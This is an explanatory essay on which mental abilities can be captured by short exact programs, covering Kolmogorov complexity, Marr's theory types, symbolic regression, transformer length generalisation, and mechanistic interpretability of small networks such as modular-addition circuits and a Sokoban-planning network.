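# Which cognitive functions can be written as short programs, and what that means for the speed of AI progress

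## What it means for a mental ability to have a short exact description

A cognitive function is an ability of a person, animal or machine, described by its inputs and outputs. Examples are adding, parsing a sentence, planning a route and recognising an object. Programmers can write some of these abilities in a few lines of code that never make a mistake. Others have so far come only from large trained networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Computer scientists and cognitive scientists have not settled which abilities can be written as short programs. The answer affects forecasts of AI progress, because a few lines of exact code can run far faster than a network doing the same job, and an AI system might improve more quickly if it could rewrite parts of itself as code.

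Adding modulo 113 and recognising a cat in a photograph are near opposite ends of the range of description lengths. Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. Recognising a cat means looking at a photograph and answering yes or no. Most people find recognising a cat much easier, but adding modulo 113 is much easier to program.

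### A table and a program

The most literal description of an ability is a table that lists the right answer for every possible input. For addition modulo 113 the table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each answer is one of 113 values, which takes about 6.8 bits to record (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice), so the whole table comes to some 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. One line of the programming language Python replaces it:

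`lambda a, b: (a + b) % 113`

The program is 26 characters long, or 208 bits at eight bits a character. It gives the right answer for every entry in the table and is about 1/400 the size. The gap widens as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 1,000,003, the table would take up about 2.5 terabytes, while the program would be four characters longer.

No such table is possible for recognising cats in photographs. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.44 million numbers, and there are about 10^308 possible black-and-white images of just 32 by 32 pixels. A table for sorting lists of a thousand numbers would also be absurdly large, but a sorting program takes only a few lines because the rule is known. Nobody knows the rule for recognising cats. In *Image Classification*, a University of Washington course lecture, Ranjay Krishna (2026) draws the same contrast with sorting and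 lists the variation a rule would have to handle: every pixel changes when the camera moves, the light varies, the cat curls up or hides behind a cushion, and cats differ from one another. Early attempts began by finding edges and corners, but nobody found a short program for getting from edges to "cat". There is also no independent standard of correctness, as there is for sums, because the right answer is whatever people would agree on, and they would disagree about some photographs.

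The programs that do recognise cats are neural networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a neural network as a function built by composing simple layers, with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure called gradient descent repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the network's error on examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. The values that flow through the layers for a particular input are called activations. Today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that treats text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformer layers contain attention heads, which let each position draw on information from others. Each head computes which earlier tokens to draw from and copies information from them forward.

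### How to measure a description

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it down, including any tables or constants it needs. A one-line program that loads a 500-megabyte file of weights therefore has a description length of about 500 megabytes.

Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object and then stops. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

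K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where x is the object spelled out in bits, p is a program, |p| is its length and U is the machine that runs it. For the addition table, K is at most the 208 bits above plus a few characters for a loop that prints all the entries. If someone filled the same 12,769 cells by rolling a 113-sided die, there would almost certainly be no program much shorter than the table itself.

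K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. The constant hardly matters for large objects, but for a 200-bit program it can be larger than the program itself. Anyone could also define a language in which the letter C runs a complete cat detector, so comparisons are fair only in an ordinary general-purpose language that nobody has tailored to the task. A working program proves that K is at most that program's length, but failing to find one, even after years of searching, doesn't prove anything about how long the shortest program must be.

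Many useful descriptions make some mistakes, and the standard way to score them is a two-part code. Its length is L(H) − log₂ P(x | H), where the first term is the number of bits for the model H and the second is the number of extra bits needed to recover the data x exactly once the model is known. Suppose someone changed 128 answers in the addition table, or 1 per cent of them. The one-line program and a list of exceptions would still describe the table exactly, with each exception taking about 14 bits to locate the altered cell and 7 to give its new value. The total is under 3,000 bits, about a thirtieth of the table, so a rule can still be a very good description if it has few exceptions.

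### Accuracy, speed, training and scope

People who disagree about whether an ability is "simple" are often talking about different things. Games show this well because their rules are exact. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) describes a short exact rule for Nim and a short approximate one for chess. In Nim, players take matches from several piles. If the number of matches in each pile is written in binary, one above the other, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Shannon knew of no simple exact rule for chess and doubted that there would ever be one. He offered a formula that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth for each available move. This formula is about as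 short as the rule for Nim, but it is wrong in many positions.

How much accuracy each extra rule adds varies between abilities. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, though the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. In the board game Go, they argue, the useful rules form a long tail, so any small set of them leaves out much of what a player needs. A claim that an ability has a short description is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how accurate the description has to be.

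A short program can be too slow to use. A program for perfect chess is short because it only has to try every move and every reply to the end of the game, then work backwards. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 lines of play and that checking one per microsecond would take over 10^90 years for the first move (the arithmetic actually gives about 10^106). Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, finds the search still hopeless on hardware about 10^8 times faster. The opposite approach is to store the answers. Shannon put the number of chess positions at roughly 10^43, which is far too many to store, but Hsu notes that complete tables now exist for endings with up to seven pieces on the board. The seven-piece set takes up roughly 150 trillion bytes. Looking up a move in these tables is quick, yet a short program generated them, so by Kolmogorov's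 measure they contain almost no information. Anyone who wants to replace a network with code needs a program that runs in reasonable time, and the shortest such program can be enormously longer than the shortest program overall.

The learning algorithm, the procedure that trains a network, is usually short. In February 2026, *Lessons From Microgpt* described a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains and runs a small language model in about 200 lines of plain Python. It quotes him as saying, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." Similarly, Lillicrap and Kording observe that under 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. Those weights embody the learned algorithm, the procedure the trained network carries out, and nobody can state it in 100 lines.

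The recipe for the cat recogniser is not short, because it includes the training photographs as well as the 100 lines of code. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of vision networks, calls the dataset the one undeniably non-compact component. AlphaZero is a harder case, because it taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. Finzi and colleagues observe that the rules of the game and the training procedure are both simple to describe, while the finished network takes up megabytes, so on Kolmogorov's definition the network holds hardly any information. They regard this as a defect of the definition, which ignores the thousands of hours of specialised computing needed to get from the recipe to the network, and they propose a measure that limits running time. Their objection seems right for the present question,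 because a recipe that has to repeat the whole training run is no substitute for the finished network.

A line of code that adds describes only one behaviour of a system that adds, and the system may use the same parts for many other things. Replacing the system's addition with that code is useful only if someone can find the part that adds and remove it. The code also doesn't describe how the system adds. People and small neural networks both do it indirectly. The vision scientist David Marr remarked that when humans do mental arithmetic, they are "doing something well, but it is not arithmetic", and small networks that learn addition modulo 113 compute the answer using sines and cosines.

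### Marr's two types of theory

In an essay subtitled "A Personal View", Marr (1977) sorts mental abilities by the kind of explanation they allow. He divides the solution of any information-processing problem into a statement of what is being computed and why, and an algorithm that specifies how. For example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has a single mathematical definition but can be carried out by several quite different algorithms, some of them optical. Marr says a problem that can be divided this way has a Type 1 theory. Once somebody has found that theory, nobody has to find it again, much as with a theorem.

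Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate was protein folding. Many forces act on the chain of amino acids as it folds. Only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and which ones matter keeps changing. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, and almost any omission will make it fail at some stage. Marr suspected that separating a figure from its background in an image was similar, and depended on many facts about how matter holds together that one "just has to sort out one by one", with performance improving as each is added. He thought English grammar might also lack the deep principles that linguists were looking for.

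Marr notes in a footnote that the two types mark a spectrum. Description length is an imperfect measure of position on that spectrum, because a few dozen untidy grouping rules would count as Type 2 for Marr and still be vastly shorter than a trained network. The claim that an ability has no compact program is therefore much stronger than the claim that it has no elegant theory.

Marr also pointed out that although finding a Type 1 theory settles the matter, failing to find one does not show that none exists. The theory may be buried under the small practical decisions that any large program involves. He worried too about the opposite mistake of accepting a neat formula that fits most of the data but does not describe how the ability works. The psychologist Béla Julesz, for example, had proposed a clean rule, based on simple statistics of brightness, for when people can tell two textures apart.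 Many of its predictions were correct, but Julesz later found textures that differed in those statistics and that people still could not distinguish.

Marr wrote that a large program without a theory "is interesting only if it does" work. Most such programs of the 1970s did not work. Trained networks do, which makes them serious candidates for Type 2 theories, as the earlier programs never were. Their success does not rule out an underlying Type 1 theory.

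### The prediction and the ways of testing it

In a 2023 forum exchange about AI systems that might rewrite themselves as code, one participant predicted, roughly, that the frame of reasoning (arithmetic, search and the application of rules) would have a short description, but the judgements that guide it would not. Shannon's chess program has the same division. Its frame lists the moves and replies, scores the positions at the end of each line, and passes the scores back, choosing the best for each side in turn. This procedure fits on a page, but it needs a formula to score the positions, and Shannon acknowledged that his was crude.

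Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect the judgements to be long. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. People have to learn a huge number of such facts from the world because no rule generates them. Good compact models do exist where the relevant part of the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The argument is plausible but not conclusive. It shows that some knowledge has to be stored, but not how much of a network's size is due to such knowledge and how much to an inefficient encoding of something shorter. A compact program that judged Go positions as well as a network does, at similar speed, would be strong evidence against the prediction.

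One way researchers look for such programs is mechanistic interpretability, in which they use a trained network's weights and activations to work out what computation it performs. They often try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Math for AI safety* asks that even a readable explanation of a circuit be validated by intervention, which means altering the parts and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted. In the strictest version, researchers replace the circuit with ordinary code and measure whether the network still does its job.

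Program synthesis is an automatic search for a program that meets a specification or fits a set of examples, and it can work without a neural network. Given a few dozen rows of the table for addition modulo 113, a search through short expressions would soon find `(a + b) % 113`. Symbolic regression does the same for formulas. It combines operations such as addition, multiplication and the sine function to find a short formula that fits numerical data with a small error. Neurosymbolic systems combine trained networks with explicit programs or logic, so their designers have to decide which tasks each part handles. In AlphaZero, people wrote the code that searches through possible moves, and a network evaluates each position.

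## Theory: what mathematics says about which functions can be short

### Most functions have no short program

The addition table shrank by a factor of 400 because it follows a rule. Most tables follow no rule, which we can prove by counting the possible programs. A function that takes ten bits as input and outputs yes or no has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs, so its table is 1,024 bits long, and there are 2^1,024 such tables.

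There are 2^n programs of length n bits, so the number shorter than k bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1. Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than 2^1,000 of these functions have a program shorter than 1,000 bits. That is less than one in 2^24, or about one in 17 million, even though 1,000 bits is only slightly shorter than the table itself. More generally, Finzi and colleagues state that when programs mark their own end, a fraction smaller than 2^−c of all strings can be shortened by c bits or more. For 20 bits, that is fewer than about one string in a million.

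The counting argument applies to functions picked at random, and mental abilities are not random functions. Addition and recognising cats both belong to the tiny minority that can be compressed. A full table of answers is impossibly large even for tiny images, while a 500-megabyte network takes up only 4 × 10^9 bits. People also learn to recognise cats from a limited number of examples, which would be impossible if the right answers followed no pattern. Whether the description can shrink much further, from hundreds of megabytes to a few kilobytes, is an open question that counting programs can't settle.

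### Why a failed search proves little

Proving that a program is the shortest for its job requires ruling out every shorter one. Running them all doesn't work, because some never stop, and no general method can identify all of those.

No program can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with K above a million bits, and print it. This second program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

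Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger result in 1974. For any formal system of axioms and rules of proof, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a K greater than L, although nearly all long strings have a K far above it. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand, and estimate that frontier AI models contain terabytes of information. So if there is no limit on how long programs may run, nobody can prove in such a system that a given network needs a program megabytes long.

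A limit on running time makes the search finite but not practical. The program for addition modulo 113 is 208 bits long, and there are about 4 × 10^62 strings of that length. Real search methods combine whole symbols instead of bits and skip unpromising branches, but they aren't guaranteed to succeed.

Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved this for formulas. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and packing that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to decide whether a target can be reached by adding given whole numbers, with repeats allowed. With 6, 9 and 20, for example, 44 can be reached (20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) but 43 cannot. To turn the puzzle into symbolic regression,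 they allow only formulas that add input variables together, supply a single data point (x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20, y = 44), and demand zero error. Some formula then fits the data if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The result still holds if formulas may include arbitrary constants, because a second data point with every value set to zero forces any constant term to be zero.

The theorem concerns finding the formula that fits best, and its proof puts no penalty on length. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) objects that plain sums cannot represent expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³), and gives a second proof that covers richer formulas. The objection doesn't undermine the first proof, because a method that handles every case has to handle sums too. But the theorem is about the worst case. The hard sums involve very large numbers, since a simple table solves the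 puzzle quickly when the target is small, and scientific data may look nothing like them.

Experiments give a better idea of how often searches fail in practice. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on data generated from 144 known formulas, with 255 points for each, so there was always a formula to find. PySR, which searches through expressions directly, did best of the systems tested, but it recovered only slightly more than 45 per cent of the formulas. NeSymReS, a transformer trained in advance on random formulas, recovered 31 per cent when the data came from the range it was trained on, and fewer outside it.

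### Short but unaffordable

A few lines of code can play tic-tac-toe perfectly in moments by exhaustive search. The same search would take far too long in chess, which has 10^120 possible lines of play. A practical measure of a function's complexity therefore has to count the program's running time as well as its length.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for both:

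Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x },

where t(p) is the number of steps program p takes. Doubling the running time costs one extra bit. This exchange rate suits the problem of finding a program. A blind search that runs all programs side by side, and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, needs roughly 2^Kt steps to produce x.

Levin's rule adds far too little for running time to show whether a program is usable. Suppose a perfect chess program is one kilobyte long, or about 8,000 bits, and takes 10^120 steps. That is about 2^399 steps, so the rule adds only 399 bits. The program could not finish within the lifetime of the universe, but it scores almost as well as one of the same length that answers at once.

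A fixed time limit works better here, with length measured by the shortest program that finishes within T steps. If T is a billion steps per move, exhaustive search is too slow, and a complete table of positions is fast enough but far too long. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that plays perfect chess within that limit.

### Information for observers with limited time

Finzi and colleagues combine a fixed time limit with the two-part code. Among all programs that run within time T, they choose the one that minimises

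|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the average length of that code for the data X. They call the length of the winning program the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much computing time can use. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that looks random to such an observer.

Encryption software shows why time-bounded entropy and epiplexity need separate names. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long stream of bits. The stream's Kolmogorov complexity is little more than the length of the key, but no fast program can predict the stream without the key. Its time-bounded entropy is therefore close to the maximum, and its epiplexity is close to zero.

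Finzi and colleagues tested language models on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells, and at every step a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify the whole rule, one for each possible combination of the three cells' colours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving and learned a great deal of structure. The amount the models could learn therefore varied widely between rules of the same length.

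However, ordinary code can do all three tasks perfectly. Simulating 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 lookups in a table of eight entries, far less computation than running a language model. The definition of epiplexity covers every program that runs within the time limit, but searching them all is intractable. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimate it using only neural networks, based on how far and how slowly the error falls during training. Their figures measure how much a network has to learn, which can be far more than the length of the shortest program that runs within the time limit.

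Theory cannot supply the missing lower bound either. The researchers prove that if one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. They acknowledge that this is very little structure compared with what natural data seem to hold.

### Programs that suit a transformer

Whether a network finds a short program depends partly on which steps are easy for it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations match those of a transformer. This program reverses a text:

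`flip = select(indices, length-indices-1, ==)`
`reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

The first line pairs each position with the position equally far from the other end, and the second fetches the token from there, so "hey" becomes "yeh". A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and remark that such models are "not realizable in any programming language". They give no argument for this claim, which is the one in dispute.

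In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) defined RASP-L, a version of RASP without the operations that a transformer could represent but would have trouble learning, such as halving a position number. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably work on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

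Sorting fits the conjecture. It has a one-line RASP-L program, and transformers generalised well to lists of 50 items when their longest training lists had at least 35. Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, has no simple RASP-L program, and transformers trained on it did no better than chance on strings just five tokens longer than those in training. Transformers also generalised well on counting, finding the most common item and copying lists without repeats, which have simple RASP-L programs, but poorly on addition and copying with repeats, which do not.

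Yet parity takes only 13 characters in Python, as `sum(bits) % 2`. RASP-L measures length in a language tailored to one architecture, so a transformer's failure is weak evidence that a task lacks a short program. Changing the setup can also remove the failure. When Zhou and colleagues had the model write down the running parity as it went, most runs trained on lengths above 35 worked on strings of length 50. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on parity, addition and copying from a transformer that passes its data through the same layers as many times as the problem needs.

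Conversely, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer may not learn a task easily even if a short RASP program for it exists, because its random starting weights mix many computations together chaotically. Zhou and colleagues present their conjecture as a way to predict performance and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the conjecture more rigorous with C-RASP, a language in which programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. Checking whether a string has more a's than b's takes only one comparison of two counts. They proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, and that an idealised learner, which fits all short inputs perfectly while keeping the network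 simple, will eventually get every C-RASP task right at greater lengths. They also tested real transformers on 17 simple string patterns, of which 13 had C-RASP programs and four provably had none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled strings of up to 150 for the 13, but failed on patterns that had no program.

It is hard to tell by eye which patterns have programs. Strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" look much like strings built from "ab" and "aabb", but transformers generalise on only one of the two patterns. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient test that separates such cases for all regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise.

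A guarantee that a learner will eventually succeed can be almost useless. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate from a C-RASP program's size how long the training strings must be to guarantee success, even if the program nests its counting only two deep. For transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do, training strings exponentially long in the program's size are enough, and in the worst case necessary.

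Program length also helps to explain an apparent counterexample. If a string has at most 50 a's, parity has a C-RASP program, which uses 26 tests to check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. Transformers still fail to generalise on it. Checking for more than 50 a's takes only one test, and transformers learn tasks of this kind almost perfectly. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, a number of examples exponential in the length of the program is enough for generalisation. The parity program is in effect a table of 26 entries, so it is longer and the number of examples given by the theorem is larger. That number is only an upper limit, so the theorem is consistent with the failure on parity but does not prove that parity needs so many examples.

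### Networks favour simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, almost all incompressible. When the researchers set the weights at random, the networks computed simple functions far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. The researchers measured simplicity by how well a standard compression method shortened the list of 128 answers, and found that a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. This bias was strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Networks that the researchers gave a weaker bias generalised worse when the target function was simple.

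The finding helps to explain why training so often finds a sensible rule among the vast number of functions that fit the examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is short. A bias towards simplicity only ranks the functions that fit. If every function that recognises cats well needs megabytes, the simplest of them needs megabytes too. The bias also disfavours some functions that have short programs, such as parity. And a network can compute a simple function in such a roundabout way that its millions of weights don't reveal the one-line program that could replace them.

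## Small networks taken apart completely

### Addition on a circle

Even when a network computes a simple function in a roundabout way, researchers can sometimes work out the method from its weights. They have come closest to a complete account in very small networks trained on arithmetic, and the best-known example is again addition modulo 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with more than 225,000 weights. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and predicts the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums, and it quickly memorised those but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed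 jump in accuracy "grokking".

The trained network places the numbers 0 to 112 around each of five circles, like the hours on a clock face. Each circle has its own frequency k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52), which sets the angle between one number and the next. The number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, each step is 1/113 of a turn, and the number 60 lies 14 × 60 = 840 steps from the start. That is seven full turns and 49 steps, or 156 degrees. The number 70 lies at 76 steps, or 242 degrees. Adding the two angles gives 125 steps. That is one full turn and 12 steps, or 38 degrees, which is also the position of 17.

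The network holds sines and cosines, not angles, so it combines them with a trigonometric identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 60 and 70 this gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38 degrees. A matching identity gives the sine. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them carry out these multiplications.

In the last step, the network measures how close each candidate answer c lies to the sum on each circle, and adds up the results:

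score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

At c = 17 every cosine equals 1. A single circle would barely separate 17 from its neighbours. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, the neighbours are 9 and 25, and both score 0.998. They are further from 17 on most of the other circles. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5, while 9 and 25 score about 1.4. The next-highest scores after 17 are about 2.6, for 1 and 33.

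The procedure fits in one line of Python:

`max(range(113), key=lambda c: sum(cos(2*pi*k*(a+b-c)/113) for k in (14,35,41,42,52)))`

This is about three times as long as the direct program for the same sums, but about 10,000 times shorter than the network's weights stored at 32 bits each.

Nanda and colleagues checked the account by replacing parts of the network. They replaced the network's own scores with a formula that had one fitted coefficient for each frequency, and the error on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the error by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

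Whether the network learned the short algorithm also depended on how the researchers trained it. They used weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions that work with small ones. Without it, or some other form of regularisation, the networks memorised the training sums and never generalised. Two networks of the same size can therefore answer the training sums equally well even though one has stored something like a table of answers and the other has learned a rule.

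### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this algorithm the clock and reported a different one in transformers that add modulo 59 with attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. These networks averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add to 4 modulo 12, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in.

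The pizza algorithm gives the score

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where p is the modulus. The extra factor shrinks to nothing when the two numbers sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks make up for this by using several circles. With one circle, a pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. After the researchers isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores, against 75 per cent for the clock formula.

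In later work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both algorithms are versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime and cannot be factored this way, so the networks use an approximate version. Each group of neurons picks out answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group's set. For 60 + 70, frequency 14 narrows the answer to 17 and neighbours such as 9 and 25, and the other frequencies rule out the neighbours.

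McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and on simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that fixed and adjustable attention produce geometrically equivalent representations and the same algorithm. The dispute barely affects description length, because either formula fits in a line or two.

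*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on modular multiplication also does addition on circles. The usual analysis had obscured this because it turned up every possible frequency instead of a handful. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitably chosen number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. Anyone relying on the usual analysis would have wrongly concluded that the network had no compact description.

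### From a trained network to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for another kind of network, the recurrent network, with a method called MIPS. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running memory called the hidden state. At each step, one function combines the old state with the new item to give the next state, and another turns that state into an output.

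MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns the task with perfect accuracy. Many sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and training produces a messy one more or less at random. MIPS therefore changes the coordinates of the hidden state until as many weights as possible are zero or whole numbers. Without this step, its program for adding up the last five numbers in a list contained constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program simply stored the last five numbers and added them.

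The hidden states often form tight clusters, and MIPS next tries to work out what each cluster stands for. If the clusters are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the clusters can stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In other networks the clusters stand for combinations of bits. The network is now a finite state machine, which is a fixed set of states and a table for moving between them. Finally, MIPS searches for the shortest Boolean or whole-number formula that reproduces each table and writes the result as Python.

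For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, a and b. The heart of its program is two lines:

`next_a = b ^ c ^ d`
`next_b = b+c+d>1`

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, b is the carry, a is the digit to write down, and `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the addition method children learn at school, but in base 2. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to confirm that the code correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

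MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given examples from each task and three attempts, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show what current models could do.

The 30 failures included adding in bases 3 to 7, keeping track of a maximum, finding the most common number, checking for balanced parentheses, and dividing binary numbers by 3, 5 or 7. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. In some networks, the states were too noisy to form a clean grid, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no simple formula fitted, though they note that a person could still have spotted the rule. Other networks, including those that found the most common number, stored information in continuous quantities that MIPS could not turn into whole numbers.

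Every task that MIPS failed to solve has a short program. It solved cumulative addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, even though the two programs differ by a single character. Its failures therefore reflect how cleanly a network happened to store its intermediate results.

### Proof length as a test of understanding

An explanation of a network can sound right and still leave out something important. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a strict test: using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Running the network on every possible input would also prove this, but it takes a very long computation. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations from any source, since it rewards both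 accuracy and simplicity.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head, and on average they were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Adding one to a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that used the separation between attending and copying took only 2²⁵, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. A shorter proof took 2²¹ operations and guaranteed 70.2 per cent. Without one refinement in how it handled the less understood parts, the shorter proof guaranteed only 34.9 per cent with about the same number of operations.

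The guarantees weakened because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. In the weights that control attention, the component that favours larger numbers is about 600 times stronger than the next. The remaining components show no pattern anyone could describe. A short proof has no room for checking how they combine on every input, so it has to allow for the most damaging combination. These worst-case errors accumulate from one part of the network to the next, even when the actual effect is small.

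The errors make it harder to prove things about a particular network, and larger networks have many more parts in which errors could build up. But the errors don't make the task itself more complex. Python's built-in `max` is always right, and anyone who replaced the network with it could ignore the leftover weights.

### A network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without any built-in procedure for planning. The researchers could predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity, and they found that this stored plan influenced what it did. At the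 start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it time to compute a better plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network keeps several maps of the grid, each corresponding to a direction of movement. High activity at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that map's direction. Small sets of weights, the same at every square, extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network backtracks. Negative activity spreads back along the path and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over.

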